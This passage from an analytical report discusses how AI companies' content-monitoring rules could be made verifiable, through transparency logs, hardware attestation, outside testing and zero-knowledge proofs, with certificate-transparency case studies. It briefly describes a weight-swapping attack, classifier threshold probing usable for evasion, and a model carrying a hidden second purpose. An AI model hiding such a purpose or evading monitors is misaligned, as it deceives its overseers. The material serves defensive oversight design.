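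If the company posted a commitment and the seal expired on schedule, the public could read the order a year later and check that nobody had rewritten it. The agency would already have the conversations by then, but reporters could ask why it wanted them and whether the judge should have agreed. They would learn how many people the monitor had flagged only if the company had also committed to those counts.

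A company might refuse to open its commitment. Under the legal framework in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022), the government can compel someone to open a commitment if it has the commitment and knows that the person can open it. The log would supply the commitment, and one of the proofs from Frankle and colleagues shows that whoever posted it knows its contents. The company still couldn't open the commitment if it had lost the random string required to do so, so the court should keep a copy of the string.

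The public could also receive some information before the seal expired. *Seldom* (2024) describes an anonymity network in which a group of organizations can unmask users. The group delays publishing what it was asked to do and why, but can release statistics in real time. An AI company could publish the number of sealed rule changes in force. A rise from 2 to 40 would be a warning even if every order were still secret. Some gag orders might forbid publishing the number, however.

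If the log is voluntary, readers can learn almost nothing from a missing entry, because it could mean that no order exists or that the company obeyed one without logging it. A missing entry would mean more if the law required a judge to post a commitment in the log before a company could comply with an order. The company could then refuse an order that had no entry, and a defendant could challenge evidence obtained through such an order. Defendants would have no chance to challenge data that an intelligence agency never takes to court.

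### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a statement, published at regular intervals, that a company has received no secret order of a certain kind. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. The theory is that a court can forbid a company to disclose an order but can't force it to keep publishing a statement that has become false.

A transparency log would be a good place for a warrant canary. Every Monday, the company could add an entry stating that no secret order had changed its monitoring rules. Witnesses' timestamps would show when the entries stopped.

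The legal theory is much less certain. A judge could decide that deliberately stopping the statements discloses an order, since they exist only to send that signal. The company would then have to choose between breaking the gag order and deceiving its users. An American company could argue that forcing it to publish a false statement violates its right to free speech, but relying on that argument would be a serious risk. Courts in other countries might give companies less protection.

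Canaries are also hard to interpret. A company may stop one because its lawyers have become cautious, and once stopped, it can't signal a second order. A large AI company may already have received secret requests for user data, in which case it couldn't truthfully publish a general canary. A narrower statement, such as "no order has added a category to our monitors", would be more informative, but that would also make a court more likely to treat its disappearance as disclosure.

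### The British order to Apple

In January 2025, the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain a way for the authorities to obtain data. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered users worldwide, including those with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud data so that even Apple can't read it.

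The public learned of the notice from a leak, which The Washington Post reported on February 7. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain later that month without explaining why. The Record reported that the law would have barred Apple from explaining if a notice was the cause. The withdrawal therefore worked somewhat like a canary, but people could understand it mainly because of the leak.

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court for complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025, saying it would be a "truly extraordinary step" to hold a hearing that nobody knew about, according to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*.

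After American officials objected, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that the government had issued another order in September, and Computer Weekly said the order applied only to British users. That month, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

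The September order caused no visible change because British users had already lost the feature, and the public learned of it from the press. A change to an AI monitor would be even easier to miss, since a company can add a category on its servers without removing anything that users would notice.

The notice remained officially secret long after it became public knowledge. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could still refuse to confirm or deny whether it held information about the notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to the tribunal's judgment of November 19, 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), two members of the US Congress wrote that Apple had permission to brief the American vice president and attorney general but not Congress.

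That judgment confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that the tribunal found the government had not shown that confirming this in the proceedings would damage national security. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ruling therefore only weakly supports disclosing an order that has not leaked.

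The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. A full hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). Later proceedings will also determine how much of the notice can become public. Meanwhile, the order stands, and the feature remains unavailable in Britain.

A public log kept by Apple could have recorded the withdrawal and its date, which customers already knew, but not the reason. If the log had also included a cryptographic commitment to the notice, the public could have used it to check whatever account of the notice the government eventually gave.

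### Which orders should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strong when an order concerns one suspect. Even a published commitment that hides the order's contents can cause harm. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, a gang might change its behavior on learning that the local judge had approved any surveillance. They suggest that judges could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts.

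*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) proposes that any process using private information about people who are not targets must follow public rules. Investigators could use secret methods only on public information and on the data of people targeted under a warrant. Under this rule, a judge could secretly order an AI company to hand over one suspect's chats, but could not secretly order it to scan all users' chats for mentions of a leaked report.

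This is a proposal, not current law, and it would have a drawback. *Secret Law* (2018) lists preventing circumvention among the reasons governments give for secret rules, and anyone with a copy of the leaked report would stop discussing it once the rule became public. In many cases the government could publish the category and keep the detection method secret. Where the topic itself is secret, officials would have to give up either the secrecy or the scanning. Giving up the scanning seems better, because if it continued in secret, nobody outside the government could object to a political category while it was in use.

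A log is most likely to deter officials who expect the public to read the order eventually. If the law ended every seal within two years, an official who wanted to monitor an opposition party would have to expect the order's release, perhaps before the next election. If the government could renew the seal indefinitely, the public might never see more than the commitment, a meaningless string of characters. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data collected for national security may stay hidden permanently. For those orders, they offer proofs of compliance and total counts. A future court or legislature could still demand the text and use the commitment to check that nobody had altered it.

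## Whether the logged classifier is the one running, and what it flags

Even without a secret order, a complete log can mislead its readers. A company could log one classifier and run another. Even if it runs the one it logged, outsiders may not know what that classifier flags, because a hash identifies a file without describing its behavior.

Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine AI developers they examined lets outsiders confirm that the system answering them is the one tested in its safety evaluation. A response may include a dated model name, but the company supplies that name, and nothing public ties it to the classifiers in use. Replicate's content hashes are more precise. An evaluator who recorded one can later request the same version, and Abraham and Bucknall treat this as a way to verify that the version served is identical to the one evaluated. This works only if Replicate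 reports its hashes honestly, since customers can't see which file a server loads.

### From source code to the running monitor

Hardware can supply evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Suppose a company publishes the software for its weapons monitor and wants to show customers that this software will screen their prompts. It needs an unbroken chain:

1. The source code compiles to exactly the same file every time, which engineers call a reproducible build. Anyone can then build the monitor and compare its hash with the company's.
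2. The company adds the expected measurement, a hash that covers all the software on the server, to a transparency log.
3. When the server starts, a security chip hashes each component before it runs and combines the results into a measurement.
4. The chip signs the measurement, together with an encryption key that belongs to that server. This is the attestation.
5. The customer's software checks the chip's signature and looks for the measurement in the log. It encrypts the prompt for that server only if it finds a match.

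In a common version of the third step, the chip updates the measurement *m* with the formula *m*′ = H(*m* || H(component)). If the server loads its firmware, operating system and monitor in that order, the final value depends on all three. An engineer who substitutes another monitor gets a different value, and loading the approved monitor afterwards won't restore the original value, because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

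The final step is to enforce the log. The customer's software could refuse to connect to a server with an unlogged monitor, as a browser can refuse an unlogged certificate. But if people use a chatbot through a web page, that software comes from the company, which sends new code on every visit and could leave out the check. An independent program, or an app whose releases are also logged, would be safer.

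The chain also needs a reproducible build. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that an attestation helps only if people can connect the measurement to source code they have reviewed. The essay reports that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for its private AI servers. Researchers can still reverse-engineer the compiled program, but this is slow, and they may miss things that would be obvious in the source.

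Cryptography could in principle protect prompts without special hardware, but it is much slower. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for private AI servers, reports that a system called THOR generates only about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second on encrypted data. At that rate, a 300-token reply would take about 25 minutes. Attested hardware is fast enough for ordinary use, but customers have to trust the chip's defenses and its manufacturer, and physical attacks have weakened some attestation hardware.

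### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built most of this chain for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple, its servers can run only code on a list the company has signed. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads this list, which nobody can change while the server runs. Apple publishes measurements of all the code in an append-only log and makes the compiled software available for inspection. A user's device sends data only to a server whose attested measurement matches a release in the log.

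A match shows that the server is running one of the logged releases, but the log may contain several. A company could log an ordinary release and another with an extra classifier, then send selected people's requests to servers running the second. Apple's design makes such targeting difficult. An outside company relays the traffic and hides the user's internet address, and each request carries a credential that Apple can't link to a person, so the equipment that assigns requests to servers can't tell whose request it is handling. If Apple added a political classifier to one release, it would have to expose many users to it to reach a particular person, and researchers could find the release in the log.

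Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for examining these releases. Researchers can check the log's consistency, download a release, start it on a Mac and modify it. They can also run requests, but only against demonstration models, so they can study the software around the production model but can't measure what the model itself would do. *PCC* (2024), an assessment of the original announcement by the security firm Trail of Bits, had raised a similar concern. It cited the cryptographer Matthew Green's remark that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning code Apple would release.

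*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed outside test so far. It confirms that Apple's devices follow the published protocol for contacting the servers. But Apple releases only part of the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the builds, so discrepancies between the specification and the shipped software are hard to find.

The team found discrepancies in how the servers handle credentials. Apple's published source code checks the signature on one type of credential, but the live service appeared to skip that check. The service also accepted combinations of credentials from different devices, which a check described in Apple's documentation should have rejected. Neither finding shows that Apple falsified its log. The measurement covers a compiled program, which may contain a check that a setting has turned off. An AI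 monitor's threshold is also a setting, so someone could read the code of a weapons monitor, confirm that it was running, and still be wrong about what it flagged.

Attestation also depends on nobody tampering with the hardware before it reaches the data center. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture and checks them again on arrival, with an outside observer monitoring the process. Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over the provisioning system for the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). Such an audit can reassure users about a process they can't observe, but it doesn't show what a model or classifier does.

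In June 2026, Apple extended the system to servers in Google's cloud that use Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a failure at one vendor should not be enough to let someone fake an attestation. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, and early users may not have had all of them.

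### Whether safety filters are part of the measurement

A company can log all its code and still change a monitor without a new log entry, because the code might read a threshold, a list of forbidden words or an entire classifier from a file that arrives after the server starts. Outsiders therefore need to know which files the measurement covers.

According to *Attestation architecture*, by Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI computing, the processor doesn't measure a model's weights, because the server loads them from disk after it has started. Tinfoil therefore packages the weights separately in read-only form, puts their hash in a public configuration file with the hashes of the firmware and operating system image, and commits the resulting measurements to a public log. An AI company could do the same with a classifier. Trail of Bits has demonstrated why this is necessary, with an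 attack that replaces a model's weights as the software loads them.

Apple says that code and model files in Private Cloud Compute have the same protection against alteration. Its announcement doesn't discuss safety filters or their thresholds. The protection stops an intruder from changing a file, but the company can still issue a new one, and outsiders will notice only if the file's hash is in the log or in something the log covers.

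A safety filter's threshold could change while its code in the log stayed the same, if the filter read the threshold from settings that Apple can change on a running server. Apple reorganized its security guide on July 7, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, includes the new contents list. One chapter covers properties that Apple can configure while a server is running and files it distributes from the cloud to manage the server's behavior. An appendix covers the programs that read such settings. The list doesn't show whether any safety filter is among them.

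It also mentions a "Private Filter Service" that answers "probabilistic membership queries", meaning it checks whether an item is probably in a set. A match list could use that function, but so could many harmless features. The description doesn't identify the sets, so the service's presence isn't evidence of content monitoring.

NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, assigned ten consultants to review Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service, for a total of 100 person-days. They assessed some of the source code and the cryptography of a component called T-Log. The review's scope also included Google's "AI Safety Modules", but that doesn't establish that the attestation covers those modules or their settings. *OpenPcc* describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Google had released a summary of the audit but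 no source code.

The same essay criticizes Private Processing, Meta's system for AI features in WhatsApp, for omitting a mandatory part of an internet standard. Apple met the corresponding need by publishing its servers' encryption keys in its log. Publishing the keys matters because an operator that can give one person a unique key can recognize that person's requests. That weakens privacy and would also make it easier to apply a special monitoring rule to one user.

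An AI company could avoid this uncertainty by publishing a complete list of what its measurement covers. The list would name every classifier, threshold, match list and written policy, and identify any value that staff can change without restarting the server. The customer's software could then refuse to use a server if any of those files was missing from the log.

### Which rules attestation can cover

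Private Cloud Compute deletes a user's data once it has answered the request. An AI monitor has to keep some data longer if it connects conversations over several weeks, stores flagged chats for two years or refers threats to the police. A company could run the monitor on attested servers and release flagged conversations through a single exit, under conditions written into the measured software. Customers could verify those conditions, but not what happened to a conversation after it left the servers.

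| Monitoring rule | What attestation could cover | What outsiders would still have to trust or test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The exact file in use | What it flags |
| Threshold | The value, if it is in a measured file | How many people it affects |
| Match list | The exact list in use | What the entries depict |
| Written policy | The text and the model that reads it | How the model interprets the text |
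| Review rule | Automatic routing to reviewers | What the reviewers decide |
| Retention period | Deletion on attested servers | Copies on other systems |
| Disclosure rule | Automatic transfers | Anything staff send by hand |

Attestation would therefore help most with rules that software applies automatically. It could show that a particular server used a threshold of 0.80, but not that a reviewer followed the logged criteria for calling the police.

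*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for running models on protected hardware and describes the security risks. Such work usually aims to keep prompts and model weights secret, but a company that adopted the technology for that purpose would already have much of what it needed to attest its monitors.

### Testing a service from outside

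If a company offers no attestation, outsiders have to rely on repeated test prompts. Language models choose words partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that anything has changed. The tester has to compare many answers and check whether they differ more than chance would produce.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin apply this approach in model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model. If the developer has released the model's weights, a tester can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with those from the commercial service. With a closed model or classifier, the tester has to compare new answers with earlier ones from the same service. Abraham and Bucknall also cite more recent work by Cai and colleagues (2025) and Chauvin and colleagues (2026) on efficient ways to detect silent updates from outside.

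The number of queries needed to detect a change depends heavily on its size. Suppose a service answers "yes" to a borderline question half the time, and an update raises this to 60%. With an ordinary statistical test, an outsider would need about 385 answers from before the update and 385 from after to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the update raised the share only to 51%, the same test would need about 39,000 answers from each period. A change one-tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many queries. Testers can reduce the number by using many different prompts, or by using the probabilities that some services attach to each word, but smaller changes always take more queries to detect.

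Services also limit how much anyone can test. Dittmar and colleagues found that one Private Cloud Compute credential allowed about 1,000 requests a day. At that rate, collecting 39,000 answers would take more than five weeks. Another limit could disable a credential for one to two months, and the team once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests in a day. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

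Outside tests can still provide useful evidence. Dittmar and colleagues ran large benchmarks on Apple's model between December 2025 and early March 2026. They repeated selected requests during that period and got the same results, which suggests that the model had not changed, even though a new model had been announced in January. This is good evidence about the model's general behavior, but the repeated requests would not have revealed a new filter for a subject none of them mentioned.

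If a test finds a difference, it rarely identifies the cause. The company may have updated the model, the system prompt or a classifier, or compressed the model to save computing power. The same GPT-5 model can also behave differently on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's own, because Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's service does not.

### Why rare content is hard to test

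A classifier is easier to test than a model in one respect, because it normally gives the same score to the same text, so a single changed result can reveal an update. But a lower threshold changes the result only for prompts whose scores lie between the new value and the old one. If a company moves its threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, and one in 500 of a tester's prompts scores in that range, a set of 1,000 prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Testers could raise that chance by collecting prompts that score close to the threshold. Evaders could use such a collection to find the threshold, so testers would have to keep it private.

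Rules for rare content are much more likely to escape notice. Suppose a company starts blocking conversations about a leaked report, and one in a million conversations is about it. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would have a 0.2% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need a sample of about 3 million.

A tester who knew about the report could find the block with a single prompt. Outside testing is therefore a good way to confirm a suspicion, but it is bad at discovering rules that no tester suspects. A journalist who suspects a chatbot blocks criticism of a minister can check within minutes. But if the rule targets the code name of an unpublished document, only people who know that name can test for it, and they may have good reason not to type it into a chatbot.

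Sending prompts can't reveal a silent flag, however many are sent, because the flag doesn't change the answer the user gets. Attestation could cover silent flags because it measures the software and doesn't rely on what the user sees. This is the strongest reason for an AI company to adopt attestation even if outside testers are already active.

### Proofs about a hidden classifier

Attestation can show that the logged classifier is running, but people also need to know what it flags. The simplest solution is to publish the classifier and let anyone test it. Publishing a weapons classifier would give too much help to people trying to evade it, so the company needs ways to answer questions about what the classifier flags while keeping it secret.

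One way is a zero-knowledge proof, like the ones that could show that a photograph is not on a match list. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked on such proofs about committed models in 2024. Suppose a company has logged a commitment *c* = H(*r*, *w*, *t*), where *w* is the classifier's weights, *t* is its threshold and *r* is a random string. A newspaper asks whether the classifier would flag one of its articles, *x*. The company can prove this statement:

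*I know values r, w and t such that H(r, w, t) = c and the classifier's score for x is below t.*

Anyone can check the proof against the commitment in the log. The newspaper learns that the classifier would not flag the article, without learning its weights or threshold. The company can't use a more lenient classifier for the proof, because a different file would not match *c*.

The proof takes a lot of computation to make because it must show that the company carried out every step of the classifier's calculation correctly. A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it reads, so a classifier with a billion parameters would need about 130 billion multiplications to score a message of 130 tokens, or about 100 words. Running the classifier takes a fraction of a second on suitable hardware, but proving each step takes far more computation than performing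 it. For 10,000 messages, the proof would have to cover 1.3 quadrillion multiplications. A smaller classifier would reduce the computation needed for the proofs, but it might be worse at recognizing weapons questions.

These proofs are best suited to occasional disputes, such as an appeal against a ban, because checking every message would take a lot of computation. Attested hardware can do something similar with much less. The server would load the logged classifier, score the newspaper's article and sign the result along with the hashes of both files. The newspaper would have to trust the hardware, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof it would need to trust only the mathematics and the proof software.

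A proof about the article is evidence about live traffic only if the service uses the committed classifier on that traffic, so it doesn't replace the chain from source code to attestation.

### Publishing results on a fixed test set

A company could tell readers much more by testing every version of a classifier on the same messages and publishing the results in its log. The test set should include content that the monitor is supposed to flag, along with lawful content that it might flag by mistake or because it has been repurposed. The table gives invented results for a weapons classifier before and after an update, with 1,000 messages in each group.

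| Type of message | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help making weapons | 940 | 970 |
| Chemistry homework | 4 | 31 |
| News reports about wars | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of the government | 0 | 0 |

The update catches 30 more dangerous requests, but it also flags nearly eight times as much chemistry homework. Neither a hash nor an overall flag rate would have shown this. Teachers who saw these results could object to the change, and the company would have to explain it.

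The zeros in the last row don't show that the classifier never flags those kinds of messages. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 messages drawn at random from some group, the true rate for that group could be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A service with 10 million conversations a day might have 100,000 that criticize a government, and a 0.3% rate would flag 300 of them. A larger test would lower this limit, but it would not rule out a classifier that flags criticism of one official whom the test set never mentions.

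The company could tune the classifier to the published messages. Changing the messages every time would prevent this, but then nobody could compare one version with the next. One solution is a fixed public set together with a sealed set written by outsiders, who would publish a commitment to the sealed messages before the company finished the classifier. The company and the outsiders could then run the test on attested hardware, which would hide the classifier from the outsiders and the messages from the company. After the company replaced that version, the outsiders could open their commitment so that everyone could judge whether the test had been fair.

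Which outsiders write the test matters as much as the cryptography. A group that works on weapons would probably write good questions about nerve agents, but it might not think to include religious sermons or an opposition party's slogans. Someone who worries about political surveillance would have to write that part.

### A second purpose inside a model

Even a careful test may miss a deliberately hidden function. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that an image-matching model could carry a second, undisclosed purpose. Most of the match-list safeguards that Apple and others proposed check the list. If the hidden purpose is instead in the model that makes the fingerprints, auditors could confirm the source of every entry and still approve a system that looks for something else.

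The result shows that a model's stated purpose and its good performance at that purpose are weak evidence that it has no other. It doesn't show that any company has hidden a second purpose in a model. Text classifiers are trained in much the same way, so a company should not assume that its own are immune, though evidence about an image model doesn't show how easily someone could hide a second purpose in a text classifier.

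If a whistleblower revealed that a model had a hidden purpose, investigators could look up its entry in the log and use attestation to establish which servers had run it. To examine the model itself, they would still need a copy whose hash matched the entry.

Preventing a hidden purpose is harder, and the best options concern where the model comes from. A company could use a model that an independent group trained and published before anyone proposed the match list. It could also log hashes of its training data and code, and give an auditor access to the data and code to retrain the model. Different hardware often produces slightly different weights, so the auditor might not get an identical file, but could compare the two models' outputs on many inputs. Any large disagreement would need an explanation. This check would miss a hidden purpose already in the training data, so the auditor would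 also have to examine the data.

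## What certificate logs have caught and missed

Web certificates provide the fullest record of how a transparency log works in daily use. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust to check who controls a name, signs the file. Each browser has a list of trusted authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who gets one authority to issue a certificate for the bank's name, and who can intercept a customer's traffic, can pose as the bank without triggering a browser warning.

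In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack led to Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues specified in 2013. The system aims to make every certificate public so that someone can find the bad ones, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing them.

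### From the authority to the browser

Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate searches the logs for customers, describes the process in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025):

1. The authority prepares a "precertificate", which contains the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise that it has accepted the entry.
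4. The authority puts these promises in the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
5. The browser checks that the certificate carries enough promises from logs it recognizes. If not, it shows an error page and doesn't load the site.

Domain owners, or services such as Ayer's, then search the logs for certificates that the owners never requested.

In the third step, the browser relies on a promise, not proof, that the entry is in the log. The security company Hardenize has pointed out that an authority and two log operators could collude to produce a certificate that has valid promises but never becomes public. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* makes this harder by requiring promises from at least two different operators. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs promises from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. Chrome stops enforcing the policy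 if it hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days.

For years, Chrome's rules allowed authorities to issue unlogged certificates, and the only consequence was that browsers rejected them. Ayer explains that some customers wanted such certificates to keep their site names private. Since June 15, 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities that Chrome trusts to submit every precertificate to at least one log before issuing the certificate. Two weeks earlier, DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging.

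### Cheaper logs since 2025

Certificate logs have changed a great deal since early 2025. Under the original specification, a reader can ask for any range of entries. *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* (Yang, 2026) explains that this burdens operators because the requests vary so much that saved copies of earlier answers are rarely useful, and the server has to query its database each time. A tile-based log instead stores its entries and hashes in fixed files, called tiles, which any web server can save and serve again.

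Chrome began accepting tile-based logs in March 2025, as long as each certificate also carried a promise from a log in the old format (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). The Chrome team proposed dropping this condition that November (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*), and the current policy no longer lists it. By December, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 used tiles, according to Ayer. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, stopped adding entries to its old-format logs and scheduled their shutdown for February 28, 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

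The speed and low cost of the new logs would matter to an AI company. They must publish an entry within a minute of promising to do so, whereas older logs commonly had 24 hours. The publisher Feisty Duck reports Valsorda's estimate that the first tile-based log costs about $10,000 a year to run. Certificate logs take in billions of entries a year, while a log of monitoring rules might take in ten a day, so cost would not be a good excuse for an AI company to refuse to keep one.

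Certificate logs would be a poor model for how long to keep entries. Each log accepts only certificates whose expiry dates fall within a set period, usually six months long, and the operator can shut the log down once they have all expired. An expired certificate is harmless, but an AI company may act on a flag long after replacing the rule that produced it. Since Anthropic keeps the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, a log of its rules would have to last at least that long.

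### How the logs exposed Symantec

On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported four days later, in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, that Google had found it through the logs. Chrome had required logging since January of that year, but only for "extended validation" certificates, which require more checks on the buyer.

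After an investigation, Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the five organizations concerned. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then found several more by searching the logs for a few minutes. After a second audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates covering 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, raising the total from 23 to 2,645.

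The logs did not contain all of these certificates. Sleevi wrote that people might have discovered the problem sooner if Symantec had also been logging its ordinary certificates. But a few public entries showed that the company's account was incomplete, and Symantec then had to investigate again. An AI company's report on its own monitoring could also be incomplete, and outsiders would need only a few contradictory log entries to challenge it.

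Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all of its certificates from June 1, 2016, which helped expose the next problem. In January 2017, *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates* (Ayer, 2017) reported unauthorized certificates for example.com and others with obviously invented details, such as an organization called "test" in "test, Korea". According to *Issue T*, Symantec's account of the affair, Ayer had identified about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities. CrossCert, a Korean partner of Symantec, had issued some of them. A draft page by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gives a total of 127 confirmed cases.

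The investigation found that Symantec had let several organizations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about security deficiencies at those organizations for some time. No log entry could have shown this. Google wrote in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that a pattern of problems over several years had destroyed its confidence in Symantec's certificates.

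Browser makers agreed to withdraw trust in stages. In Chrome, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes, it took three releases:

| Chrome version | Symantec certificates it stopped trusting |
|---|---|
| 65 | Those issued after December 1, 2017 |
| 66 (April 2018) | Those issued before June 1, 2016 |
| 70 (October 2018) | All the rest |

The cutoff in version 66 is the date from which Google had required Symantec to log all its certificates. Chrome so dropped the older certificates that outsiders had been least able to inspect before the newer ones. Firefox followed a similar timetable, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

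This case is the strongest evidence that a public log can lead browsers to stop trusting a company that breaks the rules. More than three years passed between the google.com entry and the end of that trust, largely because browser makers gave websites time to replace their certificates.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to the logs, and for over 18 months Cloudflare didn't notice. (This assumes that Fina logged the first one at about the time it issued it, since Cloudflare gives only the dates of issue.)

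Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes and left the others in force for 9 to 103 days. Three were still valid on September 3, 2025, when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described them on a public mailing list.

Cloudflare should have been one of the best log watchers in the world. It operates certificate logs itself, and it alerts customers when someone issues a certificate for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing these:

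- Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses.
- It owns so many names, and requests so many certificates for them, that staff couldn't keep up with reviewing the alerts by hand, and its filters were inadequate.
- Because the alerts were so numerous, it hadn't turned them on for all of its domains.

Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on September 1. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's program for reporting security flaws received two reports about them, but the people sorting the reports misjudged both. Cloudflare began to investigate only after someone reported the certificates to the public mailing list.

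Fina said that someone had entered the wrong address while testing its systems, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify the last claim, but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker could have fooled only software that trusted Fina, which was on Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities but not on those of Chrome, Android, Apple or Mozilla.

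Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software that uses services such as 1.1.1.1 does not, so Fina's certificates would have worked with most of that software even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. Chrome's new logging rule wouldn't have changed this, because it applies only to certificate authorities that Chrome trusts.

By the next day, contributors to the mailing list had pointed out a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. The information was already public, but apparently nobody who understood it had looked before.

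| Certificates | Who raised the alarm | Time from first certificate to public report |
|---|---|---|
| google.com, 2015 | The domain's owner | 4 days |
| example.com, 2016 | An independent researcher | 6 months |
| 1.1.1.1, 2024–25 | Outsiders | 18 months |

Three cases are too few to establish an average, and nobody knows how many bad certificates have gone unnoticed. But the cases show that a log can work correctly for a year and a half while the organization with the most reason to read it misses bad certificates recorded in it. An AI company's log would be much smaller and so easier to check, but if the company filled it with trivial edits, readers might also start to ignore the alerts.

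### Other failures by watchers and logs

A watcher can also miss entries because its software is out of date. Tile-based logs require different software to read, and in February 2025 DeBlasio warned that watchers who didn't support them might miss some certificates. A site owner who relied only on a service without tile support would get no alert about a certificate that appeared only in tile-based logs. MerkleMap, a certificate search service, objected to the format in *Static Certificate Transparency*, arguing that it made some basic searches harder or impossible and accusing Chrome of using its market position to bypass the standards bodies.

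False alarms are a problem too. In January 2026, Valsorda's team brought the readable part of an expired log back online to prevent "alert fatigue" among people whose monitoring software treated its absence as a fault, according to the discussion *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*.

The logs themselves must also be monitored. According to Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025), Chrome requires logs to be available 99% of the time, show consistent contents and give valid proofs. Its software checks all of this, and its engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Chrome can retire a log that falls short, and Mozilla may independently disqualify any log to protect its users, according to Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*. Existing websites usually keep working when a log is removed, because each certificate comes with promises of inclusion from more than one log. An AI company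 that used a single log would not have this backup, so it would be wise to submit each entry to several operators.

Mistakes can happen even when every log is sound. In late 2025, someone on the Chrome team set a waiting period of 70 days instead of 30, which delayed the approval of two of Google's own logs. Two DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list for reasons Ayer couldn't discover. Certificate authorities were supposed to check both Chrome's and Apple's lists before choosing a log, but he found 16 that had issued certificates which some or all major browsers would reject. Only five had fixed the problem when he published his findings. The rejected certificates harmed website owners, who had done nothing wrong, and their visitors.

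### Who could refuse an unlogged rule

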